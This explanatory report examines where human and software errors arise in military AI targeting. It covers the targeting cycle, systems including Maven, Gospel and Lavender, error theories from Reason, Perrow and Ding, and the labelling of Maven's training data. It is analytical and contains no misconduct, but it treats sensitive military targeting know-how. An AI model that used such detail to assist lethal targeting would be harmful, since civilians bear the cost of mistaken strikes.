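# Human roles and sources of error in military AI targeting

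## The systems, the steps of targeting and the people involved

Military targeting means choosing what or whom to attack, matching a weapon to the target, carrying out the attack and judging the result. Staffs long did this with aerial photographs, card files and paper maps. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. This software can search hours of drone video for vehicles, combine reports from many sensors on one map, or rank a long list of possible targets. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have used it in war.

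In most of these uses a person still approves the strike, but that person works with material that many others have shaped. Someone labelled the images from which the software learned to recognise a rocket launcher, someone else set the score a vehicle must reach before it appears on a screen, and an analyst recorded, perhaps years ago, what a certain building is for. A mistake by any of them can lead to an attack on the wrong place. The software also makes errors, which do harm when nobody notices them.

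### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and propose targets or actions, leaving the decision to a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the outputs of these systems into descriptions ("there is a tank in this picture"), forecasts ("the column will probably cross here") and recommendations ("attack this one before that one"). One system may offer all three or only one.

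An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore judge the safety of decision support by whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

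Whether a weapon system counts as decision support can change from day to day with its settings and orders. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has two modes that use the same hardware. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself.

Computers helped with military decisions long before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation by hand. Officers often can't check software that has learned from examples in this way, because even its developers may struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word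 "support" because it presumes that the software helps. In some of the cases they review, the software seems to have weakened the human role.

### The people who build and buy the system

Buyers, usually officials in a defence ministry, decide what the system is for, which units receive it and how well it must perform before the ministry pays. Data collectors decide which images, recordings and records to gather. If all their pictures of a truck come from a desert in summer, the system may do badly at recognising the same truck under snow or camouflage netting.

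Labellers then give each item a label, such as "launcher", "bus" or "nothing of interest", and the system learns from these labels what to look for. Developers choose the type of model and the features it will use. They may also set the threshold, the score above which the system reports something as a possible target, or leave this to the unit in the field. Testers choose the conditions in which to test the system and decide how many mistakes are tolerable.

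None of these people picks a target in the ordinary sense, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that targeting decisions, including which general types of thing to look for, can be made as early as design and development. A labeller who tags every pickup truck with a mounted frame as a military vehicle has made a small targeting decision that will apply to trucks the labeller never sees.

### The targeting cycle, followed through one invented target

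The targeting cycle runs from a commander's aims, through finding, checking and approving targets, to the strike and the assessment afterwards. Armed forces divide it in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines, including those of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. An invented case shows who does what. An enemy is firing rockets at a port and repairs its launchers in a vehicle workshop on the edge of a town.

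The cycle starts with the commander's aim, in this case to stop the rockets. The commander and staff decide what kinds of target to attack, such as launchers, ammunition stores and repair sites, and lawyers advise on which of these the law allows. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this step legal qualification and notes that it can cover a single object ("this bridge") or a whole class ("all active members of this armed group"). Qualifying a whole class saves time, but if the lawyers and commanders define it too broadly, everyone in it is exposed to attack. AI plays little part at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting higher aims is still largely an aspiration, although AI-assisted wargames may influence those aims indirectly.

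Identification takes most of the work. Software searching satellite images marks two long vehicles beside the workshop. An intelligence analyst looks at the images, compares them with intercepted radio messages and decides whether the evidence is good enough to propose the workshop as a target. A database analyst creates or updates its target record, the entry in an official database describing what the place is and why it may be attacked. This analyst decides what to enter about the workshop's function, its coordinates, the clinic two streets away and the date of the last check. Other analysts carry out target vetting, which means checking that the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate and current. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.

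A lawyer then advises on whether the workshop is a lawful target and whether the staff have checked enough. The standard for checking comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, in which case it would bind states outside the treaty. What counts as "feasible" can depend on military needs, because the same staff review fewer proposals if they spend more time on each. The commander makes the final decision in this phase and can approve the target, refuse it or send it back for more intelligence.

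AI can be used for several tasks in this phase besides the first search, such as ranking the workshop against other candidates or mapping nearby infrastructure for the estimate of civilian harm. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target.

Some days later an aircrew flies the mission. The crew needs positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that what it is about to attack is a lawful target. For a workshop, the crew must check that this is the right building and that nothing has changed since the commander approved it as a target. If either is in doubt, the crew can break off the attack. AI may help by following moving objects nearby or by showing which weapons are available. Good work earlier in the cycle may not prevent an error at this step. In a hypothetical case from Wolf, planners carefully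 verify that a factory is a military objective, but then have the pilots fly very high for their own safety, and from that height the pilots cannot tell it from similar civilian factories.

In the last step of the cycle, assessors compare images from before and after the strike and decide whether the workshop is out of action, whether to recommend a second attack and whether civilians were among the casualties. AI can help compare the images and draft the damage report. The assessors' conclusions should go back into the target record and into the commander's next plan.

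In real operations, Blanchard and Bruun stress, the phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen at once, and a decision to use force may originate in any phase before the explosion. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, drew on the same fact in a television interview in October 2026, when he denied that AI picks targets and described targeting as a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He is right in the narrow sense that a proposal from software still has to go through people. But a system that ranks targets also affects which ones the user sees and dwells on, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, so the people in the process are not choosing from a neutral list.

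### Deliberate and emerging targets

The workshop is a deliberate target. Planners listed it in advance, and the analysts and lawyers had days to examine it. Suppose one of the launchers then drives out of the workshop, and a drone crew spots it on a country road, where it is preparing to fire. Because nobody has listed the launcher at that location, it is an emerging target. Military manuals call handling such targets dynamic targeting.

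Staffs follow a shorter sequence for it: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The drone crew spots the launcher (find) and establishes its position (fix). The crew keeps it in view (track) while an officer chooses a weapon and obtains approval (target). A weapon crew fires (engage), and somebody checks the result (assess). Many of the roles are the same, but fewer people fill them, and they may have only minutes. A lawyer may give advice over a headset, and the approving officer may rank well below the commander who approved the workshop as a target.

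For a target like the workshop, people rely on a record that may have gone out of date between approval and strike, while for one like the launcher they rely on a live picture, often with no file to compare it with.

Attacks on named individuals mix the two, since a person may be on a list for months while the place and time of attack emerge on the day. Wolf finds that these attacks are also harder when software picks people out of a database, because staff then need two judgements where one was usually enough. In older practice, a soldier who met an armed man had to decide whether he belonged to the enemy group, while a team hunting a particular man had to decide whether they had found him. Now somebody must accept that person X belongs to the group, and somebody must later establish, from different data, that the man in the house is X, and either judgement can be wrong even if the other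 is right.

### Four systems in use

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up targeting, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

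Maven has spread quickly since then. Harper reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, an established acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Replacing that many systems saves work, but it may also leave analysts with fewer separate tools for checking an answer.

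Gospel is an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. It uses intelligence data and passes its proposals to human analysts.

Lavender, another Israeli system, reportedly gives most residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and proposes those above a threshold as targets. The detailed account comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. Wolf uses it as an illustration but cautions that its factual basis is disputed. The same article describes a companion tool, "Where's Daddy?", that alerts operators when a listed person gets home. Israel has responded to such press reports by arguing that critics should look at the wider targeting process, in which it says its forces verify targets as they would without AI.

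Delta is Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield. Units, drone crews and intelligence services feed in sightings, video and satellite images, and commanders use the combined picture to follow enemy forces and plan strikes. Much of its value comes from sharing this information. Its AI is mainly software that picks out vehicles and other equipment in drone video.

### What kind of AI is inside

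These products combine several techniques, and people go wrong with each in a different way.

Computer vision finds objects in images and video. The user typically sees a box around a shape, often with a score. This is the easiest output to check, because the reviewer can look at the same picture. But the reviewer sees the box before forming a view, and the label "launcher" makes a blurred shape easier to see as a launcher. A picture is also poor evidence of how an object is used. The long vehicle beside the workshop in the invented example could be a launcher or a crane lorry, and even a correct label of "lorry" would not show whose it is.

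Data fusion combines reports from different sources into one entry or one dot on a map. For example, a radio intercept, a drone sighting and an informant's tip might become a single entry for a launcher at a workshop on Tuesday. A user can easily take this for three independent confirmations, even if the informant had only heard about the drone sighting or the reports concern two different vehicles. To catch such errors, the user has to open the entry and read the original reports, but has little reason to do so when the map looks tidy.

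Systems that score people use personal data to estimate how closely someone resembles known members of a group. The reviewer may have nothing to look at except a name, a score and perhaps some of the data behind it, and a civilian can share many habits and contacts with a fighter. Wolf distinguishes choosing the features (the traits that count as signs of membership) from classifying each person. If developers choose traits that civilians also show, a reviewer who confirms that a person has those traits repeats the developers' mistake.

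Language models generate text in reply to a request, and can summarise reports, answer questions or draft a plan. Their characteristic danger is that a flawed summary reads as smoothly as a correct one. It may leave out the one doubtful source or include a detail that appears in no report, and a reader who relies on the summary without checking the reports cannot detect either error.

The language models inside Maven changed during 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, to analyse intelligence data through Maven, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude was embedded in Maven while the system supplied targeting and target prioritisation for the campaign in Iran. It is unclear from this report how much of the targeting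 output came from Claude rather than other software.

Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Maven had switched from Anthropic "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

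In October, Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Stan, he also said that users who build AI applications pick the models themselves. The roles can therefore overlap, because an officer who builds a tool inside Maven and chooses its model is doing a developer's job, perhaps without a tester. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Neither user preference nor speed measures how often a model's summaries are wrong.

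## What counts as an error and how errors pass from one stage to the next

The British psychologist James Reason defined an error in 1990 as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that "fails to achieve its intended outcome" for reasons other than chance. As Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) explain in *Good and bad reasons*, Reason separated slips and lapses, in which a person carries out a sound plan badly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. An analyst who types a 6 for a 9 in a coordinate has made a slip, while one who carefully enters the coordinates of the wrong building has made a mistake.

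Software has no intentions, so people have to set the standard for judging it. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *Machine Failing* (2024), engineers typically say software has failed when it does not meet its written requirements. By that test, a system that reports one bus in fifty as a rocket launcher works correctly if the contract allows one in twenty. For targeting, the facts are a better standard. An error is then a belief, record, software output or decision that is unintentionally wrong about the facts or unreasonable given them. This definition excludes both harm from a risk that somebody knowingly accepted and deliberate breaches of the rules, although officials often call these errors too.

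### One death, four explanations

Suppose that a bomb kills the caretaker of a school at night. Any of four invented histories could lie behind the death.

In one case, the target record contains a factual mistake. It still lists the building as an ammunition store, but the town turned it into a school two years ago. The lawyer, the planners and the commander all reason correctly from the outdated record.

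In another case, everyone knows that the building is a school and that four enemy soldiers slept in the gym one night last week and then left. The commander decides that this makes the school a military target. This is an error of judgement based on correct facts, so newer photographs would not have prevented it.

The target could instead be a real launcher 80 metres from the school. The planners attack at night with a small bomb, knowing that some guided bombs miss. (During the Kosovo war, a US Air Force general said that laser-guided bombs could be expected to hit only 80% to 90% of the time (Los Angeles Times, 1999).) This bomb misses and kills the caretaker. If the planners underestimated the chance of a miss, they made a factual mistake. If the launcher wasn't worth the danger, the commander judged badly. If neither is true, the caretaker died from a risk that somebody knowingly accepted.

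Finally, an analyst who is behind with the day's list may skip a recheck that the rules require for any record older than six months. Reason called such acts violations, a class that ranges from habitual shortcuts to sabotage. An officer who attacks the school knowing that it is only a school also breaks the rules, and that breach is far more serious.

The damage looks the same in all four cases, so investigators need the target record, the risk estimate and the rules in force at the time of the strike to tell them apart. Two explanations may apply at once, as when someone skips a check on an outdated record. Legal responsibility is a separate question with its own tests.

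Officials don't always distinguish these categories. On 7 May 1999, US aircraft in a NATO operation bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese people, as The Independent recounted a year later. The CIA director and the defense secretary called the bombing an error but added that nothing is risk-free, according to the Los Angeles Times report *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*. Yet nobody had weighed and accepted the risk of hitting an embassy. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre (1999), was more exact when he told Congress that the United States had a legitimate target but had located it in the wrong building, which is a factual mistake.

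### Latent and active errors

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, divides human failures into active and latent. Active failures do harm at once and usually come from people at the front line, such as pilots and control-room staff. Latent failures lie dormant until something else sets them off, and they usually come from people far from the event, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff. For example, a clerk who fails to update a record may cause the same explosion as a pilot who misreads a coordinate, but the clerk's mistake can be years older.

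Unlike a pilot's slip, which affects one strike, a latent error spreads to later stages of targeting, partly because people at each stage tend to pass on their conclusions without their doubts. For example, an analyst might study a blurred image and note "probably ammunition storage". The database has a field for the building's function but none for the analyst's certainty, so the entry reads "ammunition storage". A planner who searches for ammunition stores then gets a list that includes this building alongside fifty confirmed ones. A developer may later use images of all the listed stores to train software. If the building is actually a school, the software may begin to propose other buildings that look like schools.

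Reason (2000), in *Human error*, notes that the decisions behind "latent conditions" may be mistaken but need not be. For example, a commander may be right to move analysts from record-keeping to an urgent search for launchers, but the records will still go out of date.

Reason's numerical evidence came from nuclear power. An industry institute analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. People produced at least 92% of them, through design, manufacturing or their own performance, but operators initiated only about 8%. The 8% figure matches the share of root causes listed as failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52% attributed to human performance), so it seems to leave out operators who lacked knowledge or misunderstood one another. The data are also not direct evidence about armed forces.

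Reason's best-known picture of this process is the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. The main objection to the model is that nothing could refute it. Anyone who traces an accident back far enough will find some questionable decision by a manager or designer, and Reason conceded that no crucial experiment could reject the model. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote a warning that investigations can turn into a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary front-line mistake. They defend the model as a picture that people from different professions can share. That defence is fairly weak, since they also cite a survey of health professionals familiar with the model in which only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes.

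Reason gave a better answer in his 1990 paper. He accepted that the idea of latent failures would be of little value if people could identify them only after an accident, and he called for indicators measurable beforehand. Targeting staffs could do this by counting the records that nobody has checked for a year, then seeing whether proposals that rely on them are wrong more often than others.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

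The usual protection against a latent error is to have several people check a proposal. If 1,000 wrongly listed targets go to three reviewers in turn, and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors that reach them, the first lets 200 through, the second 40, and the third 8. If *n* reviewers each catch a share *c*, the share of errors that survives is (1 − *c*)ⁿ, which here is 0.2³ = 0.008.

This multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a target the first misjudged than any other target. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, criticises the Swiss cheese model's assumption that its barriers fail independently. The table compares independent reviewers with three other cases.

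| How the reviewers' misses are related | Wrong targets left after the first reviewer | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 100 of the errors appear in nobody's sources | 200 | 111 | 101 |
| All three miss the same 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All three check against the same wrong record | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second case, each reviewer catches eight in nine of the 900 visible errors, which is still 800 out of 1,000. A commander who tested the reviewers one at a time would measure 80% for everyone in the first three cases, and could not tell whether the team lets through 8 wrong targets or 200. In the second case, a fourth reviewer with the same sources would barely help, because 100 errors would remain invisible, while a new source that revealed half of those errors would help much more.

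A common-cause error is a fault in something that several checks depend on, so that it defeats all of them at once. The fault can be in a shared record. It can also be in a score that every reviewer sees before looking at the evidence, if the reviewers have automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a documented case. According to a Department of Defense background briefing of 10 May 1999, the main map that most people in the process had was from 1997. It showed an unidentified building at the target location and placed the embassy in an older part of the city. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering told the Chinese government in June that none of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*). He also said that nobody who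 might have known what the building was had been consulted.

In a message to staff (1999), the CIA director admitted that the agency had misidentified the building and that the Defense Department's process for validating targets had not caught the mistake. A check by a second organisation adds little protection if it relies on the same map. According to The Independent, the director commended a relatively junior officer for trying to raise doubts.

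Hamre told Congress that, to his knowledge, this was the only failure of its kind in all the campaign's strikes. Common-cause errors may well be rare, but the number of known cases is a minimum, because a wrongly listed warehouse, unlike an embassy, has no government to complain for it, and the error may never be noticed.

Adding checks can also make each one less reliable. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers were more willing to launch in cold weather because the shuttle had a backup seal. The first seal's failure then led to the second's. If three target reviewers relax because they know two colleagues will also look, and each catches 60% of wrong targets instead of 80%, then 64 of 1,000 wrong targets get through instead of 8. Reviewers also reject genuine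 targets. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of them would together reject about 143 of 1,000, which gives a commander in a hurry a reason to remove a check.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that extra safeguards could be enough in some systems. His theory, summarised in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, depends on two properties. A system is complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate. It is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident "normal", even if it is very rare, because it comes from the nature of the system.

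His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and operators could have handled any one of the four on its own. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Perrow thought accidents like this were far less common than those in which a component fails in a way somebody could have prevented. He attributed the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. Belgrade also looks preventable, since the error was a wrong map rather than an unexpected interaction.

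The stages of targeting can be loosely or tightly coupled. Staff planning a deliberate attack on a workshop have days to question an odd detail, but they have only minutes when a launcher emerges. Software that passes a detection straight from the drone feed to the map and on to the list of available weapons saves time but removes pauses in which somebody might have noticed a mistake.

The main objection to Perrow is that his terms are too vague to test. Leveson and colleagues observe that he sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, and that accident rates do not match his classification. He put commercial aviation and nuclear weapons in his dangerous group, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining ranks low on his chart but has a terrible safety record. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of the coupling from the number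 of accidents, which would make the argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that engineers usually choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Perrow uses the same example and agrees that people can loosen a system. His theory is still useful as a warning about speed and hidden connections, but it gives no grounds for calling a particular bad strike inevitable. Armed forces can loosen the coupling in targeting, for instance by making software return any proposal with an old record to an analyst, though some launchers will get away as a result.

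### Mistakes made when the software is bought

Ding thinks the debate over Perrow starts too late because it concentrates on how armed forces run a system once they have it, so he looks at how they buy it. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and users try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

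Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Contractors produce screens and controls that confuse people under stress. They miss dangers that an experienced user would have pointed out. And when users find a fault in late tests, the programme fields the system anyway.

His most detailed case is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Only four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor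 RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pushed for a display of that rate. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown does not mention RCA.

Two more cases involve the Patriot missile system. In 1991, a timing fault that worsened the longer the computer ran kept a battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without a restart. In the 2003 Iraq war, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements were friendly-fire incidents, and two of those killed allied airmen. Exercises had already revealed trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

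Ding contrasts this with the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had built it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several repairs within 12 hours.

These cases show convincingly that design decisions can set up a later mistake by a crew, but not how much the waterfall method raises the accident rate. Ding's three main cases are all accidents, and because the method was standard, it presumably also produced many systems that worked well. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find and never look at plants that had those conditions and no accident. Ding grants that poor training and fatigue also contributed in some of his cases, and that Kabul was one mission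 with less at stake than a missile launch.

The Pentagon now has a separate route for buying software in shorter cycles, but the National Academies judge that the department has only limited experience in moving programmes onto that route. Maven may face nearly the opposite danger to the one Ding describes, because its users can build their own tools and a tool can change before anyone has tested the last version.

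### Human error or machine error

A bad strike can often be the fault of both a human and a machine, though people tend to ask which one was to blame. During the Second World War, pilots of the American B-17 bomber kept retracting the wheels on landing when they meant to move the wing flaps. As Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) recount in *State of science*, the two switches were identical and sat side by side. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the mistake virtually disappeared. The pilots had moved the wrong switch, but the cockpit's design had led them to do it.

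With AI, people also contribute to errors at earlier stages. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a machine's behaviour is inseparable from the choices of its designers and labellers. If a system reports a bus as a launcher, someone may have trained it on too few pictures of buses, and someone else may have given the reviewer only ten seconds to look. Calling this a machine error leaves out these earlier human decisions.

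The strongest reply is that machines can fail in ways that no person chose or foresaw. When Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Ding accepts that designers would have struggled to find this in advance. Leveson and colleagues describe how the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed although every part met its specification. The legs gave off an expected burst of false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines. Software that learns from examples widens the problem, because nobody writes the rule it uses to distinguish a launcher from a bus.

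This reply is right about many failures. One can still say that people chose to use a system whose faults they could not list in advance, and that matters when deciding who should be held responsible for the result. But this is true of every failure of every such system, so it doesn't help an engineer repair any of them. To repair one, someone has to find out what the machine did. That will differ from one kind of software to another, which is one reason Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want critics to name the particular system they mean.

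People can sometimes guard against a failure without foreseeing it. In one reconstruction of the Vincennes shootdown, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received data for an aircraft that really was descending. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that coincidence, but Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted the operator whenever it changed a track number. A designer could have added that alert without predicting which two aircraft the crew would confuse.

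## Labelled data: how people teach a system what a target looks like

To teach image software to tell a launcher from a bus, developers give a training program thousands of pictures labelled by people. The program predicts what each picture shows, compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer. It has only the label to check against, so if a labeller has called a crane lorry a launcher, the program treats the correct answer, "lorry", as a mistake.

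Labelling images takes a lot of manual work. By December 2017, when Project Maven fielded its first software, people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January (Allen, 2017). Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project.

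### From footage to finished labels

Someone first has to choose the footage, and the usual mistake is to take whatever is easy to get. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had access to several years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and the team could not get it into current systems. They had to persuade other units to share new video, for instance from helicopters. Easily available footage tends to come from a few places, heights and camera angles. If every launcher in it stands on sand, then sand predicts "launcher" as well as the vehicle's shape does, and the trained system may rely on the sand. Allen says the pictures need to vary in such things as altitude, image resolution and viewing angle.

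Somebody then writes the list of categories, with a guide that defines each one. The guide might define "launcher" as any vehicle with launch tubes, raised or lowered. The typical mistake is to leave out an important category. If the list has no entry for ambulances, some labellers will tag an ambulance as a truck and others will leave it unmarked. A system trained on the truck labels reports ambulances as trucks, while one trained on the unmarked pictures does not detect them. Either way, the reviewer gets no warning that an ambulance is there.

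A category can also be too broad. +972 Magazine's disputed account of Lavender includes a complaint that the system's developers counted civil-defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data.

Labellers open the images and mark the objects on the list. Bloomberg described one of them, Jordan Wright, tracing a Russian Tu-160 bomber in an overexposed satellite picture, one of hundreds of outlines he drew in a day. Pay at his company started at $20 an hour. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* warns that the tedium of such work can cause burnout and "fatigue-driven errors". A tired labeller misses objects or draws careless boxes. The training program treats a launcher without a box as background, so the system becomes more likely to miss launchers later. Careless boxes affect the position the system reports. In an image where each pixel covers half a metre, a box that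 extends 20 pixels too far on one side moves the apparent centre of the vehicle by five metres.

Labellers sometimes give the same object different labels. A project can then take a majority vote, send the image to a senior analyst or rewrite the labelling guide. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But a two-to-one vote for "launcher" usually goes into the data as plain "launcher", with no record of the disagreement. The system then learns to give confident answers for images that people found ambiguous. Developers can avoid this by storing the split vote and training on it, although they have to pay several people to look at every image.

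Finally, an auditor rechecks a sample. A random sample is a poor choice when the important objects are rare. If one image in 200 shows a launcher, an audit of 500 images will include only two or three launchers, so the auditor can report a very low error rate while knowing almost nothing about the launcher labels. An auditor who checks only existing boxes will also never find the objects that labellers missed, and one who sees the old label first may tend to agree with it. Having someone label the sample again from scratch is better. Mistakes the audit misses go into the trained system and often into the test set.

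### Who has labelled images for Maven

Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the US armed services. Manson told The Wire China that their work was not good or consistent enough, and that some of them got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. The team then tried a series of commercial firms, with varying success.

In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a company that splits jobs into small tasks for online workers, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects. An account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed that they did not know the work was for Google or the military. Crowd-work sites in general paid as little as $1 an hour, but The Intercept gives no rate for the Maven task.

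The labels improved over the following month as Google's engineers wrote better guidelines, which suggests that the earlier instructions had caused part of the problem. Secrecy makes good instructions more important, because a worker who thinks the pictures are for a mapping product has no reason to ask whether a long pipe on a trailer needs special care.

Secrecy of this kind is not unique to Maven. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that the Australian company Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020 for language data, including Somali telephone conversations. A Somali refugee who transcribed recordings for Appen in a Kenyan camp said that he and his friends used to ask one another what the work was about. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks were for a military client.

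Labelling for Maven later moved to specialised American contractors. Scale AI, a San Francisco data-labelling company, had worked on Maven for four years by late 2025, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. Scale reports on its page *Scale STL* that it has hired more than 200 people without AI experience in St. Louis and produced 100 million geospatial annotations for the Pentagon. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over much of Maven. On 29 July 2024, it gave Scale a one-year labelling contract worth $24 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*.

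That was a bridge to a much larger contract called Sequoia. When NGA (2024) invited bids that September, it called Sequoia its largest labelling effort to date and said that Maven's computer-vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". On 25 September 2025 it awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020. The government may order up to $708.3 million under the contract but has not promised to spend that much. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) gives the term as three years with an option for four more. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery company Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among the partners.

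Enabled does all its labelling in-house. About 60% of its more than 130 employees are neurodivergent, many of them autistic, and its chief executive, Peter Kant, credits them with unusual attention to detail. The company had 25 staff when Bloomberg visited and expected revenue of $2 million that year. Observer reports that after winning Sequoia, it doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. Many of its labellers must therefore have been beginners when the work started. Kant promises "precise, unbiased data labeling", but outsiders can judge that only if the company or NGA publishes error rates.

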